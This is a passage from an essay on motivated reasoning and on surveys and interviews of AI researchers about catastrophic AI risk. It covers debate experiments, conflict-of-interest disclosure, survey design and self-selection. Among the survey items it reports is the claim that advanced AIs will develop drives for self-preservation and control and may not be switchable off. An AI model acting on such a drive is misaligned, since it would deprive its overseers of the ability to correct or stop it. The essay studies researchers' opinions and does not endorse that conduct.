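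The team had earlier tried telling participants about the bias, but it made no difference. Participants expected the other side to be biased and thought they were immune themselves. People in the debate over AI risk who accuse each other of motivated reasoning may likewise think they are immune to it.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

Students in mock lawsuits might be unusually easy to sway, so Schwardmann and colleagues studied debaters at four international tournaments, where the organisers already assign sides at random. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries, with an average of more than two years' experience. In each round, the debaters learned the motion (one was about funding geoengineering instead of trying to limit climate change) and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before speaking. They could win up to €50 for accurate answers.

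When the debating tournaments began, the two sides held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion rated factual claims that supported it 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Each gap was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The side debaters argued had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities before the debate, and only a small effect afterwards.

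An hour of debate did little to bring the two sides' views closer. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to 5 points and the gap in confidence widened to 8, but chance could explain either change. The debaters took in what they heard, since they could list more arguments for the other side than before. On the second day of the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80 percent as large as right after the debates.

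Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 had no clear effect, which suggests that most debaters were reporting what they believed. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias as less experienced ones on factual questions, but just as much in judging which side would win. The tournaments' adjudicators predicted the bias fairly well, so people on the debating circuit already knew about it.

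Part of the explanation is fairly innocent. While preparing, debaters came up with, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounted for 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 percent of the shift in confidence. Something similar could happen at work, where a researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models will accumulate examples of it, and an engineer who tries to make models useful will accumulate successes. Both could become biased just by forgetting how they got their evidence.

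Debaters whose earlier beliefs matched their assigned side scored slightly better, though the evidence is weak. If sincere believers make better advocates, an organisation that promotes its most persuasive people will tend to promote believers, even if nobody asks what they believe.

The debaters shifted only about a fifth as much as participants in earlier laboratory studies did on average. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that laboratory researchers chose unusually divisive topics, or that journals preferred striking results.

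### Earning a commission

In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) tested how a commission affects financial advice. The participants, who numbered more than 2,000 according to RIA Intel's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors*, recommended one of two investments to a client and received a commission that depended on their choice. Some learned about the commission before evaluating the investments, and others only after evaluating them privately. Both groups had the same incentive, but those who knew about the commission first were more likely to give biased advice.

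Learning about the commission first also changed what the advisers believed about the investments. Schwardmann and colleagues list a sample of 900 online workers in which the share who thought the client would prefer the investment with the commission differed by 34 percentage points between the two groups. But Gneezy and colleagues found that the bias disappeared when they removed every possible justification for recommending the worse investment. People seem to need some ambiguity to deceive themselves, and the evidence on AI catastrophe has plenty. If the same limit applies to AI, lab staff and safety researchers should agree about how a model scored on a test and disagree mainly about what the score implies.

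Advisers may also follow the advice they give clients. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche with 99 participants. People who earned a commission for recommending an asset were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves.

Larger payments don't necessarily change beliefs more. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants do a boring task and then tell someone else that it was enjoyable. Those who got $1 for saying so later rated the task 1.8 points higher, on an 11-point scale, than people who got nothing. Those who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people who had lied for $1 felt better if they decided they had told the truth. The experiment had only a few dozen participants, so it is weak evidence. But if the explanation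 is right, a safety advocate on a modest salary could have persuaded themselves more thoroughly than a lab engineer who can say they are there for the money.

### Bankers buying their own houses

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied mortgage managers' own house purchases in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, which Bénabou cites. They used the attendance list of an industry conference in early 2006 to pick 400 mid-level managers who issued, bought or sold bonds made from bundles of mortgages. They traced every home these managers owned between 2000 and 2010 through public records. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who worked outside property law.

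Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least stopped buying more. In 2005, the managers bought about 12 second homes or more expensive replacements per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The managers were no quicker to sell before the crash, and over the decade their simulated portfolios of houses and cash returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' after adjusting for age. Managers on the selling side of the mortgage-bond business did worse than those on the buying side, as one would expect if people come to believe their own sales pitch.

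The managers clearly weren't hiding from clients a danger they saw themselves, but it is harder to show that they were deluded. The difference between them and the lawyers in 2005 could be due to chance, so they may have been about as optimistic as other well-paid people. Their incomes had also risen by more than a third during the boom, and the records don't show whether they had bet against housing in other ways. Cheng and colleagues accept that even a rational person with all the available information might have missed the bubble.

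This test would be hard to repeat with AI researchers. It worked for housing because a crash would hurt anyone who owned a house, whereas no investment pays out after human extinction. A lab employee who stops saving for retirement may expect a catastrophe, or may expect AI to make everyone rich.

### Telling selection from training

Economists have long argued about whether studying economics makes people selfish or selfish people choose to study it. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Economics majors betrayed their partner about 60 percent of the time, and other students about 39 percent. Either explanation would fit this difference, so the researchers also questioned students at the start and end of a term,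 asking, for instance, whether they would return a lost envelope of cash. Students in an economics course that emphasised game theory moved further towards dishonest answers than astronomy students did, which suggests the teaching had some effect.

In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, Frey and Meier (2003) studied real donations. They used five semesters of records on about 28,000 University of Zurich students, who regularly decide whether to give to two social funds. Economics students didn't become less generous as they progressed through their degrees. Business students gave the least, which Frey and Meier attributed to the kind of people who choose the subject.

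Both results could be right. A course might change what students say about a lost envelope within a term but not affect their small donations for years. Similarly, a job at a lab or a safety organisation might change how people talk about AI risk without changing what they would bet on.

The best evidence in both studies comes from comparing people early and late in their training, and researchers could do the same with AI jobs. Suppose people about to start safety jobs put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent on average, and people about to start other AI jobs put it at 5 percent. Three years later the averages are 26 and 8 percent. A survey then would find a gap of 18 points, but 15 of those existed before anyone started work. Both groups became more worried, perhaps because of the same news, and only the remaining 3 points could be an effect of the job. Even those may have another cause,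 because people who were already worried may react more strongly to the same news.

The researchers would have to follow the same individuals throughout, including those who quit, or they could mistake attrition for a change of mind.

### From a few hours to a career

None of these studies randomly assigned anyone to a job. The roles lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and the stakes ranged from a few dollars to part of a course grade. An AI job can last for years and brings a salary, colleagues and, at some labs, shares that could be worth far more than the salary.

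The debating study gives a rough idea of how much disagreement a short spell of advocacy could explain. The debaters' 7-point gap was between beliefs not far from 50 percent, so one side's odds were about 1.3 times the other's. If the same ratio separated two people whose estimates of AI catastrophe were around 5 percent, one would say about 4.4 percent and the other about 5.7. A single afternoon of arguing for one side couldn't produce the actual disagreements, which are far larger. Hubinger's estimate, for example, is above 10 percent, and LeCun's is effectively zero.

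Several years in a job might change belief more than a short experiment does, but the experiments can't settle this. The effect could accumulate as employees hear more arguments for the same conclusion each working day, or it could level off within a week. Employees also have time to notice their mistakes, and can resign if they stop believing in the work. On the other hand, the question of AI catastrophe leaves more room for self-deception than the lawsuit experiments did, because nobody can look up the answer, whereas the participants in those experiments were guessing a figure that a judge had already set.

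It was also obvious what each participant in the experiments stood to gain by believing. A safety researcher at a frontier lab has incentives both to believe and to doubt that advanced AI is dangerous, so the experiments don't predict which way that person's beliefs will move.

A safety fellowship with more good applicants than places could get close to random assignment by choosing among them by lottery. If the organisers surveyed these applicants before the draw and again a few years later, any difference between winners and losers would show the effect of being offered a place.

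### Why disclosing an interest may not help

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) notes that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. People speaking about AI risk could state their employer, funders and shareholdings and let listeners adjust for them. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make matters worse. Even when listeners know an adviser is biased, they don't discount the advice as much as they should. Advisers who have disclosed an interest may also exaggerate more, partly because they feel entitled to after giving a warning and partly because they expect listeners to discount what they say.

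Suppose an impartial expert would put some risk at 10 percent, and an adviser who gains by exaggerating it says 15 percent without disclosing that interest but 20 percent after disclosing it. If the listener subtracts 3 points because of the disclosure, they end up at 17 percent, further from the impartial figure than if the adviser had disclosed nothing. The same would happen in reverse with an adviser who gains by playing the risk down.

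*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports separate studies of the two motives for exaggerating and concludes that both can make advice more biased. Sunita Sah and colleagues found in 2013 that people who trust an adviser less after the adviser discloses a conflict of interest may still feel more pressure to follow the advice. That pressure probably matters more to a patient in a doctor's office than to someone reading an interview with an AI researcher.

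Other researchers have asked whether these results hold outside simple experiments. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers who had reputations to protect and helped clients value jars of coins. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results differ, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can limit the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

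That is a poor description of most people who talk about AI risk, who probably believe what they say. Their listeners can learn from a disclosure that a bias is possible, but not how large it is or, for lab staff, even its direction. Reputation is also a weak safeguard, because a forecast of catastrophe may take decades to prove right or wrong.

Listing the weaknesses in their own case reduced bias more among Babcock and colleagues' litigants than hearing about the bias did, and this method can be used without knowing the direction of the bias. A survey could have a random half of AI researchers write down the best evidence against their own view before giving a probability. If the estimates of safety researchers and other AI staff were closer together in that half, some of the usual gap would come from neglecting evidence they already had.

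## Surveys of AI researchers and who answers them

The two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance of future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 16.2 percent (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 researchers, and only about 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

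The UCL team answered the title question of Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That overstates the data, because someone can be seriously concerned about one danger while worrying more about another.

### A probability and a greatest worry

AI Impacts asked for a probability, while UCL asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The same views could therefore produce different results in the two surveys. Suppose 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and are nearly certain that AI will flood the world with false information. All 100 might name false information as their greatest worry. AI Impacts would then report a median of 5 percent, and UCL would report that nobody named existential risk. Conversely, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at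 one in a thousand may still name it, because nothing else would be as bad.

When AI Impacts asked about concern instead of probability, it got answers much like those in UCL's survey. Its respondents rated eleven possible problems, and 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem. Manipulation of public opinion came next, at 79 percent. UCL's respondents chose from a list of harms, and their top three were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. So the two samples may well have held similar opinions.

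Researchers in both surveys were also fairly hopeful. In the UCL survey, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at least a 5 percent chance. A third survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe, covered 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

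UCL's 3 percent also depends on how the team sorted the written answers. They read 3,718 answers and gave each up to three labels. "Existential risk" went to 3.4 percent, "alignment and control" to 4.0 percent, and "disempowerment", meaning a loss of human agency, to 1.0 percent. Someone whose answer was labeled "alignment and control" worries that AI won't do what people want, and may or may not be thinking of a catastrophe. Counting all three labels brings the share to as much as 8.4 percent, close to the 8.8 percent for misinformation, though it is lower if some answers got more than one of the three. Because respondents each gave one worry and the team used 51 labels, almost any particular danger will look like a minority concern. Even the most common worry, malicious use, reached only 10.6 percent.

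The AI Impacts figure is sensitive to wording as well. Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the extinction question.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, but within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

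The second row describes only one of the ways the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet the people who saw it gave higher estimates. Each person saw only one version, so the group's answers were inconsistent even though no individual's were. Spelling out a mechanism probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may give steadier answers, but it would be a mistake to treat 5 percent as meaningfully different from 3 or 8.

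The median and the mean can give very different impressions of the same answers. Suppose ten researchers give estimates of 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. The median is 5 percent, but the few high answers pull the mean up to 16.3 percent. Four of the ten answered at least 10 percent. In the real survey, between 41 and 51 percent did, depending on the wording. A writer can therefore make AI researchers sound calm by quoting the median, or frightened by quoting the mean or the share who answered at least 10 percent.

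Many researchers seem to think that the danger from AI is real and that most people who fear it don't understand it, so the same respondent could be counted in opposite headlines. When AI Impacts asked 671 people how far other people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, about 55 percent said to a large extent or almost entirely. On a separate question, 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

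### Who received an invitation and who replied

| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | June to July 2024 |
| People invited | Authors in six leading AI venues in 2022 | Authors of AI-related papers posted online from January 2020 to February 2024 |
| Invitations | 18,459 working addresses | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 or an equivalent gift | None |
| Reported response rate | 15% | 7.6% |
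| Respondents | 2,778 | 4,260 |

AI Impacts invited people who had published at competitive conferences or in one leading journal. UCL surveyed a wider pool that included scientists in other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Three quarters of UCL's respondents said their job mostly involved AI. The UCL survey was only in English.

UCL's 7.6 percent response rate also overstates how many people completed the survey, because it counts all 7,595 who started it. Only 5,318 finished, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited.

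Low response rates leave room for nonresponse bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. At least 41 percent of the AI Impacts respondents who were asked put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more. If none of the researchers who ignored the invitation would have given an estimate that high, only about 6 percent of everyone contacted holds that view; if all of them would have, about 91 percent does. Neither extreme is at all likely, but the response rate alone can't rule them out. Narrowing the range requires some reason to think the 85 percent who didn't respond resemble those who did.

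Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had answered their survey and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were only 61 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66 percent, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69 percent. These differences are sizeable, but they wouldn't change the result much unless the under-represented groups held different beliefs, and mostly they didn't.

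This check can't detect the bias critics care about most, because a professor who thinks talk of extinction is silly and deletes the email may have the same job, sex and citation count as a colleague who answers it. The survey's other precautions are better evidence about that bias. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the $50 payment gave people with no interest in catastrophe a reason to take part. In a pilot, people offered the money were substantially more likely to respond than people who weren't. Only 10 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample can't have consisted mainly of enthusiasts or campaigners. But the emails named some of the survey team's affiliations and linked to earlier surveys in the series, which had been in the news, so a suspicious recipient could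 have worked out that the survey would ask about catastrophe.

AI Impacts sent at least four reminders, so comparing early and late respondents would be another test. People who answer only after the fourth reminder are probably more like those who never answer than people who reply within the hour are. If the late group gave much lower risk estimates, the true median would probably be below 5 percent.

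O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection affected their survey, but they report no comparison between people who answered and people who didn't. They didn't pay respondents, so academics who already cared about the social effects of technology may have been more willing to take part, which could have pushed the answers towards misuse, misinformation and jobs. If people alarmed about advanced AI were especially eager to say so, the bias could have run the other way.

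### The critics and Katja Grace's reply

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the framing of AI Impacts' survey undermines its findings. They say that asking for probabilities treated AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hid the variety and uncertainty in what they think. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the survey.

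The criticism about privileged knowledge is a good one, and Grace and colleagues concede much of it. They write that AI researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting, and that the large effects of question wording are evidence against the accuracy of the answers. In the clearest case, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, while others, asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, gave an even chance by 2116. These forecasts are about 70 years apart, although the two events are nearly the same.

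A poor forecast can still accurately record what someone believes, and a comparison between jobs depends on beliefs. The complaint that averages hide variety is weaker, because Grace and colleagues also published the spread of answers and emphasized how widely researchers disagreed. Asking people only for their greatest worry arguably hides more, since it leaves out their second greatest.

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Grace wrote that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was, perhaps partly because the team had described the 2022 survey so briefly. The 2024 paper on the 2023 survey gives much more detail, and its account of the payment and the vague invitation is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that only worried people reply. It doesn't answer the objection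 about forecasting, but that objection would no longer apply if readers stopped quoting the number as a prediction.

The UCL team also had views about which risks deserve attention. They criticise the field of AI safety for putting speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones, and present the 3 percent as a corrective. That is no reason to doubt their figures, but each team chose a question that suited its interests. The organisation concerned about extinction got a result that made extinction look like a mainstream concern, while the group that considers it overemphasised got one that made it look marginal. This can happen without any dishonesty if researchers simply ask about what they think is important.

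O'Donovan and colleagues also say their results support the idea that distance from a technology makes it more enchanting, which they connect with MacKenzie's certainty trough. The evidence for this is thin. The researchers they surveyed were much more enthusiastic than the public. Fewer than 1 percent thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36 percent in a 2023 survey of the British public. And even if worries vary widely across the profession, each researcher may be quite sure that the problem is bias, or jobs.

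### Industry and universities

In the AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5 percent on the extinction questions. If a company salary made people play down catastrophic risk, industry researchers should have given lower estimates. On a related question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, both groups also gave a median of 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome, although industry researchers gave slightly more weight to good outcomes.

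This is evidence against the simple claim that researchers worry less about AI because companies employ them. It is weaker evidence about frontier labs, because "industry" here means any company whose staff publish at AI conferences, and most such companies wouldn't have to close if governments restricted the most advanced models. Nonresponse also leaves a larger gap in the data for industry staff than for academics. Some industry staff may not have replied because they worried about what their employer would think, even though the survey was anonymous.

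In UCL's comparison, researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype (7 percent against 4) or the effect on jobs (9 against 7) as their greatest worry. Almost none named environmental damage, which was the main worry of 2 percent of university researchers. Motivated reasoning would predict the environmental result, since data centres are an awkward subject for companies that depend on them, but it would not predict the greater worry about hype. Researchers in firms may see more hype because they work closer to sales departments.

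Copyright is a better test of self-interest, because AI companies have much to gain from using other people's text and images freely. Tech Brew (2025), covering UCL's first results that April, reported that 25 percent of those in the AI industry thought companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public, and that academics were closer to the public. In the later paper, O'Donovan and colleagues report that 43 percent of those in industry and 47 percent of those in universities wanted companies to get explicit permission from creators, and that answers did not vary significantly between the two groups.

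### Safety researchers and everyone else

The largest differences appear when a survey separates out safety researchers, which neither of the big ones did in its published results. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did so with 111 respondents. (This is separate from the interview study that Field, Douglas and Krueger published in 2026.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading AI conference, and about 10 percent replied. They rated nine statements from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree. These are the average ratings:

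| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
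| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers to almost everything, while safety researchers' answers differed. Safety researchers disagreed strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, and the other two groups leaned slightly towards agreeing. The three groups were much closer on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, one of the more speculative steps in the argument for catastrophe. They disagreed widely about whether people could then turn it off. Surprisingly, industry staff rejected the idea that safety work wastes time more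 firmly than safety researchers did.

The survey included very few safety researchers, however. Field puts them at 9 percent of the sample, or about ten of 111 people, but about a fifth of the sample dropped out before finishing. Probably only seven safety researchers rated these statements, because every average in the safety column is a whole number of sevenths (1.57, for instance, is 11 divided by 7). Most of the safety researchers in the survey had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, ERA, which also funded the study.

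With only seven fellows in the sample, one unusual answer can matter. If one of them had switched from strongly disagreeing to strongly agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, the fellows' average would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14, still far below the academics' 3.27. One person's answer therefore can't explain the gap between fellows and academics in this sample. The gap between academics and industry staff on the same statement is only 0.30, and one of the 14 or so industry respondents could have produced nearly all of it. The more serious problem with the fellows' answers is that they all applied to the same programme, passed the same selection and spent time with the same people, so their seven opinions may be worth little more than one or two independent ones.

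In Field's survey, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. They may think the risk deserves attention but gets too much of it, a coherent position that neither side of the public debate would claim.

### Whether people are calm because they haven't read the arguments

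Field attributes the disagreement to differences in knowledge. Respondents said how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. Fifty-eight percent had at most heard the name of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Sixty-three percent had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation.

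Respondents who were less familiar with safety research tended to be less worried. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, part of the gap in concern between safety researchers and their colleagues is due to the safety researchers' expertise.

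The AI Impacts survey shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Respondents who had thought a lot about the issue had a median extinction estimate of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues warn that this difference is hard to interpret. More thought presumably improves people's judgement, but people who are already worried also have more reason to think about the issue.

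The same goes for vocabulary. Trammell's filter would produce this result, because anyone who found the first argument weak would have stopped before reaching instrumental convergence. Most people who can define the term would be those who were persuaded along the way, even if learning the definition changed nobody's mind.

The safety researchers in Field's sample could also account for much of the correlation between familiarity and concern. They know the terms because of their job, and they are worried. Combining them with a hundred people who know less and worry less would produce a correlation even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. Looking only at academics would be a fairer test. The correlations also weren't strong. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

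An engineer could apply Field's argument to the safety researchers instead. Those in the survey were somewhat less familiar than the other respondents with standard ideas in machine learning, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, which represent how many uncertain quantities depend on each other. By the same reasoning, alarm would come from not knowing enough about how AI systems are built. Field tested people on AI safety terms and general machine learning terms, but not on the sceptics' best arguments, so someone who had read all of those arguments and none of the safety literature would have counted as uninformed.

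One part of the survey can separate the effect of knowledge from that of sorting, because Field randomly assigned what people read. Each respondent got one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology in different ways, and one of these was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that avoided existential risk. Afterwards people were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the knowledge explanation, because just 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading doesn't make anyone an expert. The result is consistent with people having fairly settled outlooks that a new argument does little to change.

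Whether people expect AGI may matter more than their vocabulary does. About half of UCL's respondents thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5 percent gave existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were far more likely to name hype (10 percent against 2). A person who doubts that AGI is coming has little reason to fear it, whatever their job. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues also found that believers in AGI were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing that very powerful AI is coming seems to lead some people to work on safety and others to build it, which is roughly how the founders of several labs describe their own careers.

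### Surveys of people who have already sorted themselves

In February 2026, attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, took a survey. The results cover the 59 who agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and their mean was 34 percent. The closest AI Impacts question, which covered the next 100 years, had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent. The safety leaders' median is five times as high, but their mean is less than two and a half times as high. Part of the difference could be due to timing, since more than two years of rapid progress separate the surveys.

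Sorting alone could produce numbers like these. Of the ten imaginary researchers whose estimates ran from 0 to 80 percent, the four most worried have a median of 30 percent and a mean of 37.5. If a summit drew its guests at random from the most worried two fifths of ordinary AI researchers, its survey results would be much like the real ones, even if the guests had learned nothing new. The real attendees may have learned a great deal from their work on the subject, but the survey results don't show what they thought before they began it.

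Self-selection is easiest to see in an audience. Before a Harvard event in 2026, the audience's median estimate was in the 40 to 60 percent bin, well above even the safety leaders' 25 percent. The speakers could not have influenced that estimate, and few people in an audience have special knowledge of AI. The most likely explanation is that the people who chose to attend were already frightened, so the poll is not a good measure of opinion at Harvard. Respondents to a professional survey with a 10 percent response rate also select themselves. They differ from that audience only in how strongly they do so, which nobody knows for the survey.

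Surveys of safety leaders are still useful for learning what safety leaders think. The median leader thinks humanity will more likely than not avoid catastrophe, contrary to many people's impression of the field. Forecasting panels also select their members, but for their record of accuracy instead of their interest in AI.

### More than half for slowing down

In November 2026 the question shifted from how dangerous AI is to what to do about it. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle presented this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

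The AI Impacts survey gives a rough baseline for 2023. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 percent of respondents chose slower progress, 38 percent faster, and 27 percent the current speed. A majority for slowing down in 2026 would be a large shift if the two questions were equivalent, but they aren't quite. Someone who wants frontier labs to slow down but hopes for faster progress in medical AI would answer them differently. "Slower" also means something different in each year, because AI was progressing much faster in 2026 than in 2023.

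The figure could also rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 35 percent of AI researchers still favoured slowing down, but were twice as likely as the others to answer the survey. Out of every 100 researchers, those 35 would carry the weight of 70 against the others' 65, so about 52 percent of respondents would favour slowing down. A twofold difference is large but plausible. The AI Impacts survey paid people and kept its topic vague, yet industry staff were still little more than half as likely to reply as other researchers. The gap could easily be wider in an unpaid survey that announced its subject.

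Some real change in beliefs is also plausible, since researchers had seen three more years of progress and Axios' reporters had found lab insiders increasingly worried during 2026. But beliefs about risk hadn't changed much in the previous period of upheaval. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, and researchers' forecast of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer. The median extinction estimate stayed at 5 percent, and the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. On the question about long-run effects, the average chance given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent.

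Researchers can support slowing down without having a high estimate of extinction risk. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of a leading AI society, in which 77 percent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. They also cite a Pew Research Center survey in which AI experts were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. Researchers may want a slower pace because they worry about jobs, misinformation, or the power of a few companies.

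For most AI researchers, though, favouring a slowdown is closer to a statement against interest than giving a probability is. They could lose funding, jobs and the chance to work on the newest systems if the field slowed down, whereas giving a probability of 5 percent risks none of these. Academics have less to lose from restrictions on frontier labs and might gain some influence, so the most informative figure would be the share of industry staff who favoured slowing down. A repeat of the AI Impacts question would also help. Grace's team surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still said the results were coming soon.

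## Interviews and fieldwork in labs, universities and safety groups

Interviewers can ask what happens to a researcher who raises worries about AI over lunch, which a survey counting worried researchers can't record. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. The main subject was an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better and better AI systems, eventually without needing people. The group included 11 current and former frontier lab scientists, nine academics, three people from other companies and two from nonprofits.

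Only 14 percent of the people the interviewers invited took part. The interviewers found seven participants through published papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and the other ten through recommendations or contacts at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that also funded the study. They asked for the names of people who might disagree, which should have widened the range of opinion. But these methods were unlikely to reach a professor who finds the idea of dangerous AI too silly to write about, so the real gap between labs and universities could be wider than the one they found.

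### Why labs and universities disagree about explosive progress

Most of the current lab scientists thought AI could take over AI research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics more often thought this would take conceptual breakthroughs. Both groups had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a frontier lab scientist objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected gradual change.

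One sceptical PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with a groundbreaking idea, but expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that the interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development. They disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process, and how soon.

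Lab staff attributed the split partly to sorting, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs, and partly to having seen more themselves. The former lab scientist who credited the insiders' outlook to first-hand experience said that people in the labs remember objections from two and four years earlier that "just turned out to be false". Those failed objections are a good reason to expect more progress, and Field reported in August 2026 that AI had since passed some of the milestones the interviewees had named. But the four former lab scientists had watched much of the same progress and still disagreed about the path ahead, so experience is probably not the whole explanation, unless theirs was already out of date.

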